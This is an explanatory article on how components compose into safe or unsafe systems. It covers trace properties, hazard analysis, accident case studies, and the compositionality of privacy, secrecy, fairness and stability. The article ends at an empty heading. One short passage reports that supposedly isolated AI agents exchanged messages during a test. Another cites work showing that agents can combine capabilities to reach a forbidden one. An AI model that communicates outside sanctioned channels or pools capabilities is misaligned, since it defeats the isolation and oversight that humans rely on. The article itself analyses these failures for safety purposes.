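# Composing safe AI and autonomous systems from components: how to specify what must never happen and design parts that prevent it

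## Components, composition and outcomes that must never occur

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, chooses what to do and acts, without a person directing each step. Engineers usually build one from several parts. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the usual components as sensors, decision and control logic, communication links, and actuators, such as brakes and motors, which act on the world. AI systems made only of software similarly combine a language model, the tools it can call, and the checks that developers put around both. Different people, and often different companies, design these parts, each with its own specification and tests. A system can still kill someone even if every part passed its tests. Researchers who work on composing safe systems therefore study when facts about the parts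 are enough to establish that the whole is safe, and how to design parts for which they are enough.

### Parts and their surroundings

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. Those other entities are the system's environment, and the system boundary separates the system from them. A component is a part of a system with its own interface, the part of the component's boundary where inputs arrive and outputs leave. Each component is itself a system, down to the level where the analyst has no interest in looking inside.

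The environment of a component therefore contains the other components. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems?*, points out that designers must know something about the other components to verify one, although dividing the work into components was supposed to spare them that. The established remedy is contracts, which pair what a component assumes with what it guarantees. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, report a case from the University of Graz in which a flight simulator's rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same production pedals did not break in the certified aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator software did not reproduce the dip, so pilots, missing that cue, pressed the brakes longer and harder than they needed to. The handbook prefers correcting the software to fitting better pedals, which would have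 treated only the symptom.

Composition means joining components so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others, or part of their surroundings. People compose specifications, protocols and evaluations as well as hardware and programs. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, they mostly do so ad hoc, with parts that nobody designed to work together.

### A vehicle that must stop

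An automated vehicle might have three components. An obstacle detector reports stationary obstacles ahead, a planner receives the reports and issues a command to brake, and a brake controller turns the command into braking force. The detector is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, not from written rules.

The vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The detector reports stationary obstacles at a distance of 60 m. The brakes act 0.5 s after a report and then slow the vehicle by 5 m/s every second.

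- Distance covered during the reaction time: 20 × 0.5 = 10 m
- Distance covered while braking: 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m
- Total stopping distance: 10 + 40 = 50 m

The vehicle, moving at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², stops in 20 / 5 = 4 s. Its average speed while braking is 10 m/s, so it covers 40 m, which matches the braking formula, speed squared over twice the deceleration. It stops 10 m short of the obstacle.

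The assumed deceleration is modest. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), a page on the United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, records a proposal to apply 5 m/s² as the minimum performance of service brakes on buses and heavier goods vehicles. The 60 m detection distance is less certain. Engineers can measure braking on a track, but the detection distance depends on a learned component, and the National Academies state that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. They also ask how anyone would formally specify that an image contains a car. The calculation still assumes 60 m.

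The stopping distance depends on the speed, the delay between the detector and the brakes, and the deceleration, so no single component determines it. Whether 50 m is short enough also depends on the detector.

A trace is one possible history of a system, written as a sequence of states or events. For the vehicle, two numbers are enough to describe a state, and the successful stop looks like this:

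| Time after detection | Distance to obstacle | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 20 m/s |
| 0.5 s (brakes act) | 50 m | 20 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 32.5 m | 15 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 20 m | 10 m/s |
| 3.5 s | 12.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 4.5 s | 10 m | 0 m/s |

In other traces of the same vehicle, detection happens later, the road is wet or there is no obstacle. A requirement sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, therefore treat a property as a set of traces. A program has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. Their traces are infinite, so when a program halts, its trace repeats the last state forever.

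### "Never" and "eventually"

Requirements on traces take two basic forms, safety and liveness, whose names come from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property states that something will not happen, while a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport was writing about programs that run several processes at once. His example of safety is that a program started on correct input cannot stop with the wrong output, and his example of liveness is that the program does stop. He later described the distinction as one between what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do. For the vehicle, "it never touches an obstacle" is a safety property and "it eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property.

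Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact. Write σ for a trace, σᵢ for its first i states, and σᵢβ for those states followed by some continuation β. A property P is a safety property if, for every trace σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β. In other words, every trace that violates P reaches a point after which no continuation can make it satisfy P.

An investigator can identify when a safety property was violated, because a single occurrence of the forbidden event violates the property whatever happens afterwards. Anyone with a log of the journey can check each state in order until they find the first one in which the vehicle is touching the obstacle. A monitor can make the same check while the system runs.

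P is a liveness property, by contrast, if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in P. A vehicle that has wandered about for six hours may still arrive, so no finite log can disprove "eventually arrives". "Arrives by noon" is a safety property because, if the vehicle has not arrived by then, a log that ends at noon disproves it. "The brakes act within 0.5 s of a report" is a safety property for the same reason. Requirements that protect people from moving machines nearly always need a deadline of this kind, since brakes that are only guaranteed to act eventually may act after the machine has hit someone.

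Many requirements mix the two forms, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove this for any property P, let Q be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every trace except those that are in Q but not in P. The traces common to Q and L are then exactly those in P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then lie in Q but outside P, and deleting them from Q would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of Q.

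Designers can use the theorem to split requirements. "Reaches its destination without touching an obstacle" splits into two requirements: the vehicle must never touch an obstacle, and it must eventually reach its destination. The two need different arguments. The first is easy to satisfy on its own, since a vehicle that stays in the garage satisfies it.

"Safety" as a technical term is broader than its everyday meaning, the absence of harm. Alpern and Schneider count first-come-first-served as a safety property. The bad event is serving a later request before an earlier one, which may harm nobody. Safety in the everyday sense therefore needs a separate definition.

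### Reliable and safe

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, which are events that bring unplanned and unacceptable loss. Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish reliability, the continuity of correct service, from safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Leveson considers the belief that parts which do not fail cannot cause accidents to be among the most pervasive in engineering. It is wrong because accidents can happen when no part has failed, and parts can also fail without causing an accident.

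A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it dependably makes its product while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. A machine that often breaks down can still be safe if it always fails into a state that hurts nobody. For example, a vehicle that halts for shadows on an empty test track is unreliable as transport but does no damage. The same halt could be lethal on a motorway with a lorry behind, so whether a machine is fail-safe depends on its environment. Leveson adds that human operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that did not suit the circumstances. She notes that operators at Three Mile Island followed the instructions from their training, and that this led to the accident.

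The two aims can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank fails less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, which can cause more damage.

Leveson remarks that if a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, nobody says that the brakes failed. In the running example, suppose the automated vehicle's brakes begin to act only 30 m from the obstacle. The brake controller delivers 5 m/s², as specified, so it has no failure on its reliability record, but the vehicle still hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

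For Leveson, a component that meets its stated requirements has not failed, however bad the requirements are. Avižienis and colleagues use "failure" more broadly, and also count cases where a system complies with a specification that misdescribed its function. Leveson's narrower sense is more useful for thinking about composition because it separates replacing a broken part from rewriting a wrong requirement. But it applies only where requirements have been stated, a limit that the column in Communications of the ACM illustrates with a quip from Young, Boebert and Kain that a program without a specification cannot be incorrect, only surprising.

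### Loss, hazard, constraint

Leveson and Thomas define three terms that designers can use to state a target other than reliability. A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, property damage, pollution or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the environment. A constraint is a condition the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard.

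Engineers separate hazards from losses to focus on what they can control. Whether a release from a nuclear plant kills anyone depends on the wind and on where the nearest city is. The plant's engineers control neither, but they do control the release, so they treat it as the hazard. A hazard need not lead to a loss every time. The definition also excludes states that the system must enter to do its job, so flight is not a hazard even though an aircraft in flight can crash.

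One of the handbook's sample hazards is a vehicle that does not keep a safe distance from terrain and other obstacles. The running example lets designers put a number on "safe distance":

- **Loss:** someone dies or suffers injury in a collision.
- **Hazard:** the vehicle is closer to a stationary obstacle than the distance it needs to stop.
- **Constraint:** the vehicle always keeps at least that distance.

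At 20 m/s, before the detector has reported anything, the required distance is 50 m, so an unreported obstacle 45 m ahead already puts the vehicle in a hazardous state. The obstacle might be a dog that wanders off, but in the worst case it stays. The distance constraint is itself a safety property in Lamport's sense, so it is violated at a definite moment, which comes before the collision.

Constraints can conflict with each other and with the purpose of the system. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of automated train doors, which must not open unless the train is stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. Often the surest way to satisfy a constraint, such as that a bomb must never go off by accident, is not to build the system at all, but then it cannot serve its purpose.

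### "Most of the time" and "all the time"

Rushby sorts the properties people want from a system by how often they need them to hold. Some need to hold only "most of the time", since people can tolerate a laptop that sometimes locks up, a car that does not start one morning, or a music player that loses a playlist. But people want protection "all the time" from a laptop that catches fire or a car that fails to stop.

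Reasoning from components works well for properties that need to hold only most of the time. Designers test each part under the conditions they expect, and what they learn about the parts is enough to get the common cases right. A rare bad combination requires only a restart. An "all the time" property must hold in every trace, and the traces of a composed system include orders of events that no test of a single part produces. Lamport observed that concurrent processes have far too many possible orders to test exhaustively. Rushby writes that when an "all the time" property fails, investigators generally find an unexpected interaction among the components, which is also why aviation regulators certify complete aircraft and engines rather than their parts.

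In Lamport's worked example, a producer puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is 0 ≤ n ≤ b, where n is the number of messages in the buffer. The producer checks for room before each deposit, and the consumer checks that the buffer is not empty before each removal. Lamport first shows that the assertions about each process are consistent with that process's own steps. He must also show that no step of either process can make an assertion about the other false. No step in this program can. For example, between the producer's check and its deposit, the consumer can only remove messages, which leaves more room.

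Adding a second producer, an exact copy of the first, can make the buffer overflow. When only one place remains, both copies can check the buffer, find that place free, and each deposit a message. Each copy runs the same program that was correct with one producer, but the assertion "there is room" holds only in an environment where nothing else can fill the space.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) extends the point to agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through tools. It proves that two agents may reach a forbidden capability by combining what they can do, even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest case needs only three capabilities and one rule by which two of them together yield the third. The paper concludes that validating components one by one gives no formal guarantee about the system, however carefully the components are designed. A single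 counterexample is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show how often real combinations go wrong, or whether a designer who knows which two capabilities are dangerous together can keep them apart.

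## How components that work as specified produce accidents

Rushby divides the unintended interactions behind system failures into two classes. In the first, components affect each other through a pathway that nobody planned. In the second, they interact through a planned pathway, but in a way the designers did not expect.

Shared hardware is a common source of unplanned pathways between components. Older airliners gave the autopilot and the flight management system separate computers, so a faulty autopilot could send the flight management system bad data but could not stop it from calculating. On newer aircraft, many functions share processors and networks. Rushby explains that a faulty program can then overwrite another program's memory or take all the processor's time, and a faulty transmitter can block every other component's messages. Designers can close these pathways by partitioning,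 which confines components to permitted channels.

Suppose the automated vehicle's obstacle detector and planner share a computer. On a crowded street the detector has many objects to process, so the planner waits an extra second for the processor. The brakes now act 1.5 s after the report instead of 0.5 s, which leaves only 30 m for braking, and the vehicle again hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. Each program met its deadline when engineers tested it on its own computer, and no design drawing would show that the number of people on the pavement can delay the brakes.

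Software agents can also find ways to interact that nobody planned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a test that July.

Components connected by a planned pathway can cause an accident when one sends data that the other wasn't designed to handle. The detector might report an obstacle, lose it for a tenth of a second, and report it again. If the planner treats every report as a new obstacle and restarts its calculation, it may never start braking. The planner's designers expected steady reports, but nobody had made that a requirement.

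### Reused parts and competing protections

A part can also cause an accident when engineers reuse it where its original assumptions no longer hold. Suppose the manufacturer fits the same detector, planner and brakes to a coach that travels at 25 m/s. The coach needs 75 m to stop, 12.5 m before the brakes act and 62.5 m while braking. The detector still reports an obstacle at 60 m, as specified, and the coach hits it at about 12 m/s. A range of 60 m was enough only because the first vehicle drove at 20 m/s, and the engineers who specified the detector had no reason to mention speed.

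Components that work well alone can also conflict when combined. Telephone engineers were the first to study this, when they added services to ordinary calls, and they call it the feature interaction problem. For example, call waiting plays a tone to a subscriber who is already talking, while call forwarding on busy sends the new caller to a different number. If a subscriber has both and a second call comes in, the exchange cannot do what both services require. Neither specification covers this case, because each was written as if the other service did not exist. Ten features make 45 pairs to check and 20 features make 190, not counting groups of three or more.

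Protective functions are especially prone to conflict because their designers tend to give each one the power to override normal operation. For example, a vehicle might have one function that brakes hard for obstacles ahead and another that prevents hard braking when a lorry follows closely. Both protect the passengers, but when there is an obstacle ahead and a lorry close behind, they send the brakes conflicting commands.

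Testing a component alone can show how well it meets its specification, but it cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. A sceptic could still call these accidents ordinary component faults, arguing that the planner should have coped with flickering reports and the detector should have had a longer range. One way to test this objection is to take real accidents and ask whether a better part, tested alone, would have prevented them. The answer depends on whether "better" means closer to the existing specification or built to a better one.

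### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999, and controllers never heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board, whose *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the probable cause as the descent engines shutting down too early. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt that the engines had shut down early.

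Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust could tip the lander over, so a signal from a single leg was enough to trigger the shutdown. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 m, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the movement made the sensors signal contact for a few milliseconds. Tests had revealed these false signals well before launch.

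The system requirements had a provision that would have dealt with the false signals. According to JPL's board, the software was to read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander entered the atmosphere, to avoid the sudden changes in processor load that had caused trouble on other missions. But it was not to use the readings until the lander was 12 m above the surface, a height the project later raised to 40 m. Engineers left out this restriction when they carried the requirements over into the software specification.

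The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. If two readings in a row showed contact, it set a stored flag to "touchdown". At 40 m it checked whether any sensor was showing contact, which at that height would mean the sensor was broken. The legs had stopped shaking by then, so every sensor passed. But no instruction had reset the flag, and the software was now permitted to act on it, so it shut down the engines. The lander was descending at 13 m/s and would have struck the ground at about 22 m/s.

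This depended on how long the false signal lasted. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could not produce two readings in a row, one of 20 milliseconds or more always would, and one between those lengths might, depending on its timing. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test, and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. In both tests, the longest signal would have caused an early shutdown.

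The interaction followed a planned pathway from the sensors to the software. As its written specification required, the software declared a landing after two consecutive readings from a sensor that it had not marked as bad. A sensor that gave no false signals would have prevented the accident, but nobody had asked for one. The board concluded that a unit test, which exercises one piece of software by itself, would have caught the problem if the requirements had included protection from false signals. Engineers had tested the software with a sensor stuck permanently on, and it correctly ignored that sensor.

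The objection is partly right here. The fix was a single line of code, which programmers added to the software for the 2001 lander. But they had to know how the legs behaved to see that the line was necessary. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors.

The project also nearly found the problem by testing the parts together. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs while the touchdown software was running, but a wiring error hid the sensors' signals. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check it, but did not unfold the legs again. Shortly before the landing, a team of experts listed an early touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them. An engineer discovered the flaw only afterwards, while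 testing the 2001 lander. The engineer pressed a touchdown button too soon, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down early.

### Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen, and all 71 people aboard died. They had been flying on crossing courses at about 36,000 feet. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. As a further protection, both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, directs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

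The German accident investigators (BFU) reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders, radio recordings and radar. The times below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS directs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev pilot starts to descend |
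| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS directs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS directs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, both still descending |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead to the right, although it was on their left.

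Either instruction might have prevented the collision if it had been the only one. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. There would also have been no collision if both crews had followed TCAS, according to a BFU passage quoted in *Überlingen*, a blog post by the company MiGFlug. Together, the two protections sent both aircraft down, an instance of the feature interaction problem that killed 71 people. The signals reached the crew through planned pathways, by radio and from their own instruments.

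The crew also lacked a clear rule about whether to follow TCAS or the controller when their instructions conflicted. The BFU named this among the systemic causes, describing the regulations on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the required response differently because the international rules were ambiguous. According to MiGFlug, for example, one manual forbade manoeuvres against TCAS, while the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a back-up to air traffic control, which a crew could take to mean that the controller had priority.

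Not every part worked as specified. According to the BFU, one immediate cause was that air traffic control noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the prescribed separation. Only one controller was working while another rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years at quiet times of night. An earlier instruction would have kept the aircraft apart before TCAS needed to act, so in this sense a better component would have prevented the accident.

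Better TCAS equipment, however, would still have directed the Tupolev to climb. Testing the equipment in isolation would show that this direction was correct, but not what a crew would do if a controller contradicted it. Airliners carry TCAS for occasions when air traffic control has failed to separate two aircraft, so the rules for using it have to cover a controller who notices the danger late and tries to help.

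### Tempe

At Überlingen, two protections were active at once and conflicted. Uber's engineers foresaw a similar conflict in their test vehicles and switched one protection off to prevent it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of those vehicles, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was in control, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

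Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), this braking worked when a person drove and switched off automatically when Uber's system drove. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals, and Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between emergency commands from two sources. The module had needed no such rule while only Volvo's system could send these commands, so reusing it with Uber's system broke an old assumption.

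Uber's own system had a more restricted form of emergency braking. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this pause began. Uber feared that without the pause, false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres. If the danger remained after that second, the system braked up to its limits, but only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently.

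The Volvo was travelling at about 20 m/s, the same speed as the vehicle in the stopping calculation. Its radar first detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, when she was about 107 m away, more than twice the 50 m needed to stop in that calculation. But the system classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 s before impact, and then the one-second pause began.

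The outcome would probably have been much the same without the pause. The vehicle's deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 s to reach its braking limit of 7 m/s², which was longer than the time it had left. The operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and she began to steer 0.02 s before the impact. According to records, her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the drive.

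The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. The NTSB also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing its functions. Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking active, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a steady speed, so the real system might have done worse.

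Improving Volvo's emergency braking would have changed nothing, because it was off. The objection is strongest for Uber's software. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and found that it would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the collision. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on an accident it had already studied. The new software was also built to a new specification. It allowed for people crossing anywhere and kept an object's past positions when the classification changed. The old software reported no sensor or system failure during the drive. Tested alone against its old requirements, it would not have had to predict the woman's path.

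When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on while Uber's system drove. Uber could change its radars alone, but it needed Volvo's help to settle which system takes priority when both send emergency commands to the same brakes. The companies agreed that priority would depend on the circumstances.

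## Which properties carry over from parts to whole

The Mars lander's engineers knew a lot about its parts, but this was not enough to predict what the lander would do. Whether knowledge of a part carries over to the whole depends on the property. Some properties of a part hold in any system that contains it. Others hold in a weaker form that designers can calculate beforehand, and others can disappear when designers connect the parts. The difference also affects how useful it is to test a part. The column in Communications of the ACM points out that if properties do not compose, the results of analysing them probably don't either.

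### Limits that a component sets for itself

Suppose the vehicle's brake controller compares each request from the planner with a limit of 5 m/s² and sends the smaller value to the brakes. If a faulty planner requests 9 m/s², the controller commands 5 m/s². "The controller never commands more than 5 m/s²" is a safety property, and an engineer can prove it from the controller's program without knowing anything about the planner, so it stays true whichever planner the manufacturer later installs.

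The proof carries over because it covers every possible sequence of requests, and any particular planner sends only some of them. Connecting the planner can therefore remove some of the controller's possible traces but cannot add any. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) say that a system satisfies a property when T ⊆ P, where T is the system's set of traces and P is the set of traces the property allows. Any subset of T is then also a subset of P.

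This works only for properties about what the component itself controls. It does not work for "the vehicle stops before the obstacle" or for the earlier example, "there is room in the buffer", which a second producer could make false by filling the last place. The proof also assumes that other components act on the controller only through requests and cannot, for example, overwrite its memory. Many useful properties require further assumptions about the other components, and designers can state these assumptions in contracts.

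The same reasoning applies to liveness properties, but few of them hold in every environment. For example, nobody can prove that the controller will eventually brake if the planner might never send it a braking request.

### Privacy that weakens at a known rate

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Let M be a program that adds random noise before it publishes, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ in one person's record. M is differentially private at level ε if, for every set S of possible outputs,

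Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, changing one person's record can make an output at most about 1.65 times (e^0.5) as likely.

Suppose a program publishes whether a person has an illness, but gives the true answer with probability 62.2% and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then 1.65 times as likely if the person is ill as if they are healthy, so ε = 0.5. A reader who thought illness and health equally likely should raise their estimate of the chance of illness to 62% after seeing a "yes". If a second program publishes the same fact with independent noise and also gives "yes", the two ratios multiply to about 2.72, which is e^1, and the reader's estimate rises to 73%.

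Two releases at ε = 0.5 therefore give at most ε = 1.0. The values of ε add up because the probabilities of independent outputs multiply. Designers can set a limit on ε for the whole system and divide it among the components, but the total grows quickly. Ten releases at ε = 0.5 reach ε = 5, and a reader who saw ten "yes" answers could be 99.3% sure.

The addition rule requires each program to draw its noise independently. If two programs share their randomness, results that each reveal nothing on their own can reveal everything when combined.

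### Secrecy

Let s be a secret bit, and let r be a bit chosen by a fair coin toss. One component publishes r. Another publishes s XOR r, which is 0 if s and r are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Secret s | Random bit r | First component publishes | Second component publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each component publishes 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the secret s is, so each output alone has ε = 0. But the outputs agree when s is 0 and differ when s is 1, so anyone who sees both knows s.

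Clarkson and Schneider describe a general version in which a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all k, even across separate executions. It could output one share on Monday and another on Tuesday, and there would be nothing wrong in either day's log.

Checking secrecy, unlike checking the brake limit, requires comparing several traces. Suppose the second component publishes a 1. Whether this reveals anything about the secret depends on what the component could have published if the secret had been different, and the log of one run does not contain that. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's whole set of traces is one of those sets. Another of their examples is a mean response time below one second over all executions. Whether a slow run is acceptable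 then depends on how fast the other runs are.

Removing traces can break a hyperproperty. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit h, and nothing determines which. The possible outputs are the same whatever h is. A version that always outputs h produces only outputs that the original could produce, but it reveals the secret. Composition can have this effect if the system is connected to a scheduler that always picks the third option. The brake limit carried over because connecting components only removes traces, but that isn't enough to guarantee that a hyperproperty carries over.

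Some hyperproperties, such as observational determinism, still hold when traces are removed. Observational determinism requires that two runs that look the same to the public at the start keep looking the same. Any violation can be shown with two traces, and removing traces cannot create a bad pair. Engineers can check the requirement by analysing two copies of the system side by side, with the same public starting state and different secrets, and proving that the public never sees a difference. That is an ordinary safety property of the pair of copies. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this method works for any hyperproperty whose violations can always be shown with at most a fixed number of traces.

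In the example with r and s, however, the secret leaked even though no traces disappeared, because the reader of the combined system could see more than the reader of either part. So a secrecy property that still holds when traces are removed can still fail to carry over from the parts to the whole.

### Noninterference and feedback

Security researchers have studied this problem mainly through noninterference, Goguen and Meseguer's requirement that deleting every action by users with access to secrets would not change what other users see. For systems that make random choices, Clarkson and Schneider give a version that they credit to McLean. For any two traces of the system, there must be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. Someone who sees only the public events therefore cannot rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

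Two components can each satisfy this and still leak when connected. Suppose component A may receive one secret message from outside. A and component B each toss a coin and, on heads, send the other a secret message. At the end, each component publishes whether the total number of secret messages it sent and received was odd or even.

Neither announcement reveals anything on its own, because the component's coin flip makes odd and even equally likely whatever messages arrive. When A and B are connected, both count every message that passes between them, so their totals differ only by the message from outside. The announcements therefore agree unless an outside message came. In effect, B publishes a random bit r and A publishes s XOR r, where s is 1 if the outside message came and 0 otherwise.

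The leak depends on the loop between the two components. If B sent its message somewhere else, A would not count it, and B's coin would still hide the difference between the totals. This fits McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback, which Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved. They also gave a method of composition that preserves noninterference when there is feedback. McLean found a similar pattern for a wider family of secrecy properties, which generally survive when two systems run side by side or when one feeds the other, but not when outputs return as inputs.

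Designers can also require a property that a system always has if all its parts have it, however they are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) proposed one such property, restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. McLean's simpler alternative, separability, requires secret and public activity to be completely independent, as if in two unconnected systems. Separability also composes, but few practical systems have it, since even a component that keeps secrets usually needs to react to public events.

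### Universal composability

Cryptographers face the same difficulty with protocols, which may be secure alone but insecure when many copies run at once. Ran Canetti's universal composability, introduced in 2001, guarantees that a protocol stays secure in that setting but requires a stronger proof. Designers first describe an ideal version of the service, in which a trusted party privately collects everyone's inputs and gives each person only the output they should have. They then prove that no outside program can distinguish the real protocol from the ideal one, even if it chooses all the inputs, reads all the outputs and communicates with the attacker throughout. In the ideal version, a simulator has to imitate the real protocol's messages without knowing the secrets.

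If the proof succeeds, any larger system that is secure with the ideal service is also secure with the real protocol. Like the brake limit, secrecy carries over because the proof covers every environment.

The component that published s XOR r fails the test if other programs can supply r. An outside program that chose both s and r can check whether the published bit is correct, and a simulator with access to neither will be wrong half the time. The component passes if it draws r itself and never releases it.

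Some useful protocols cannot pass the test if the parties only exchange messages. One example is a commitment, the digital equivalent of sealing a choice in an envelope and opening it later. To achieve it in Canetti's sense, two parties also need something they both trust, such as a random string that neither of them chose.

### Fairness and stability

A system can be unfair even if each of its parts is fair. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants who pass two screening programs, and counts a program as fair if it passes equal shares of two groups. Each group has 100 applicants, and each program passes 50 from each group. In the first group, both programs pass the same 50 people, who all get loans. In the second, one program passes the 50 people the other rejects, so nobody gets a loan. The share of a group that gets loans depends on how much the programs' choices overlap, as well as on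 each program's pass rate.

Unfair parts can also make a fair whole. If one program passes 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, and another does the reverse, the bank can toss a coin to choose the program for each applicant. Both groups then have an average pass rate of 50%. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, began the general study of such cases and showed both this effect and its opposite, in which fair parts make an unfair whole. They concentrated on individual fairness, which requires that similar people be treated similarly, and found that group-based measures can be misleading in composed systems.

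A combined system can also satisfy fairness measures by abandoning its task. A bank that refuses every applicant, for example, has equal pass rates across groups. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes this kind of failure in groups of interacting language models. The paper also argues that safety depends primarily on how the models are connected. The earlier loan example supports only the weaker claim that connections matter as well as parts.

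Stability, the tendency of errors to die away, can disappear when a system switches between controllers. Suppose two controllers, P and Q, steer a vehicle whose position and heading may both be slightly off. At each step, P removes the position error but leaves a heading error twice as large as the position error had been. Q removes the heading error but leaves a position error twice as large as the heading error had been. Either controller, left in charge, eliminates any error within two steps. If they alternate, the error doubles at every step:

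| Step | Controller in charge | Position error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | P | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Q | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | P | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | Q | 16 | 0 |

The numbers are artificial, but the same instability can arise in any vehicle that switches between a normal controller and a fallback. Designers can restore stability in this example by requiring each controller to run for at least two steps at a time. They can also look for a single measure of total error that shrinks under both controllers, since it would then shrink however the vehicle switched between them.

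### Capabilities that become dangerous together

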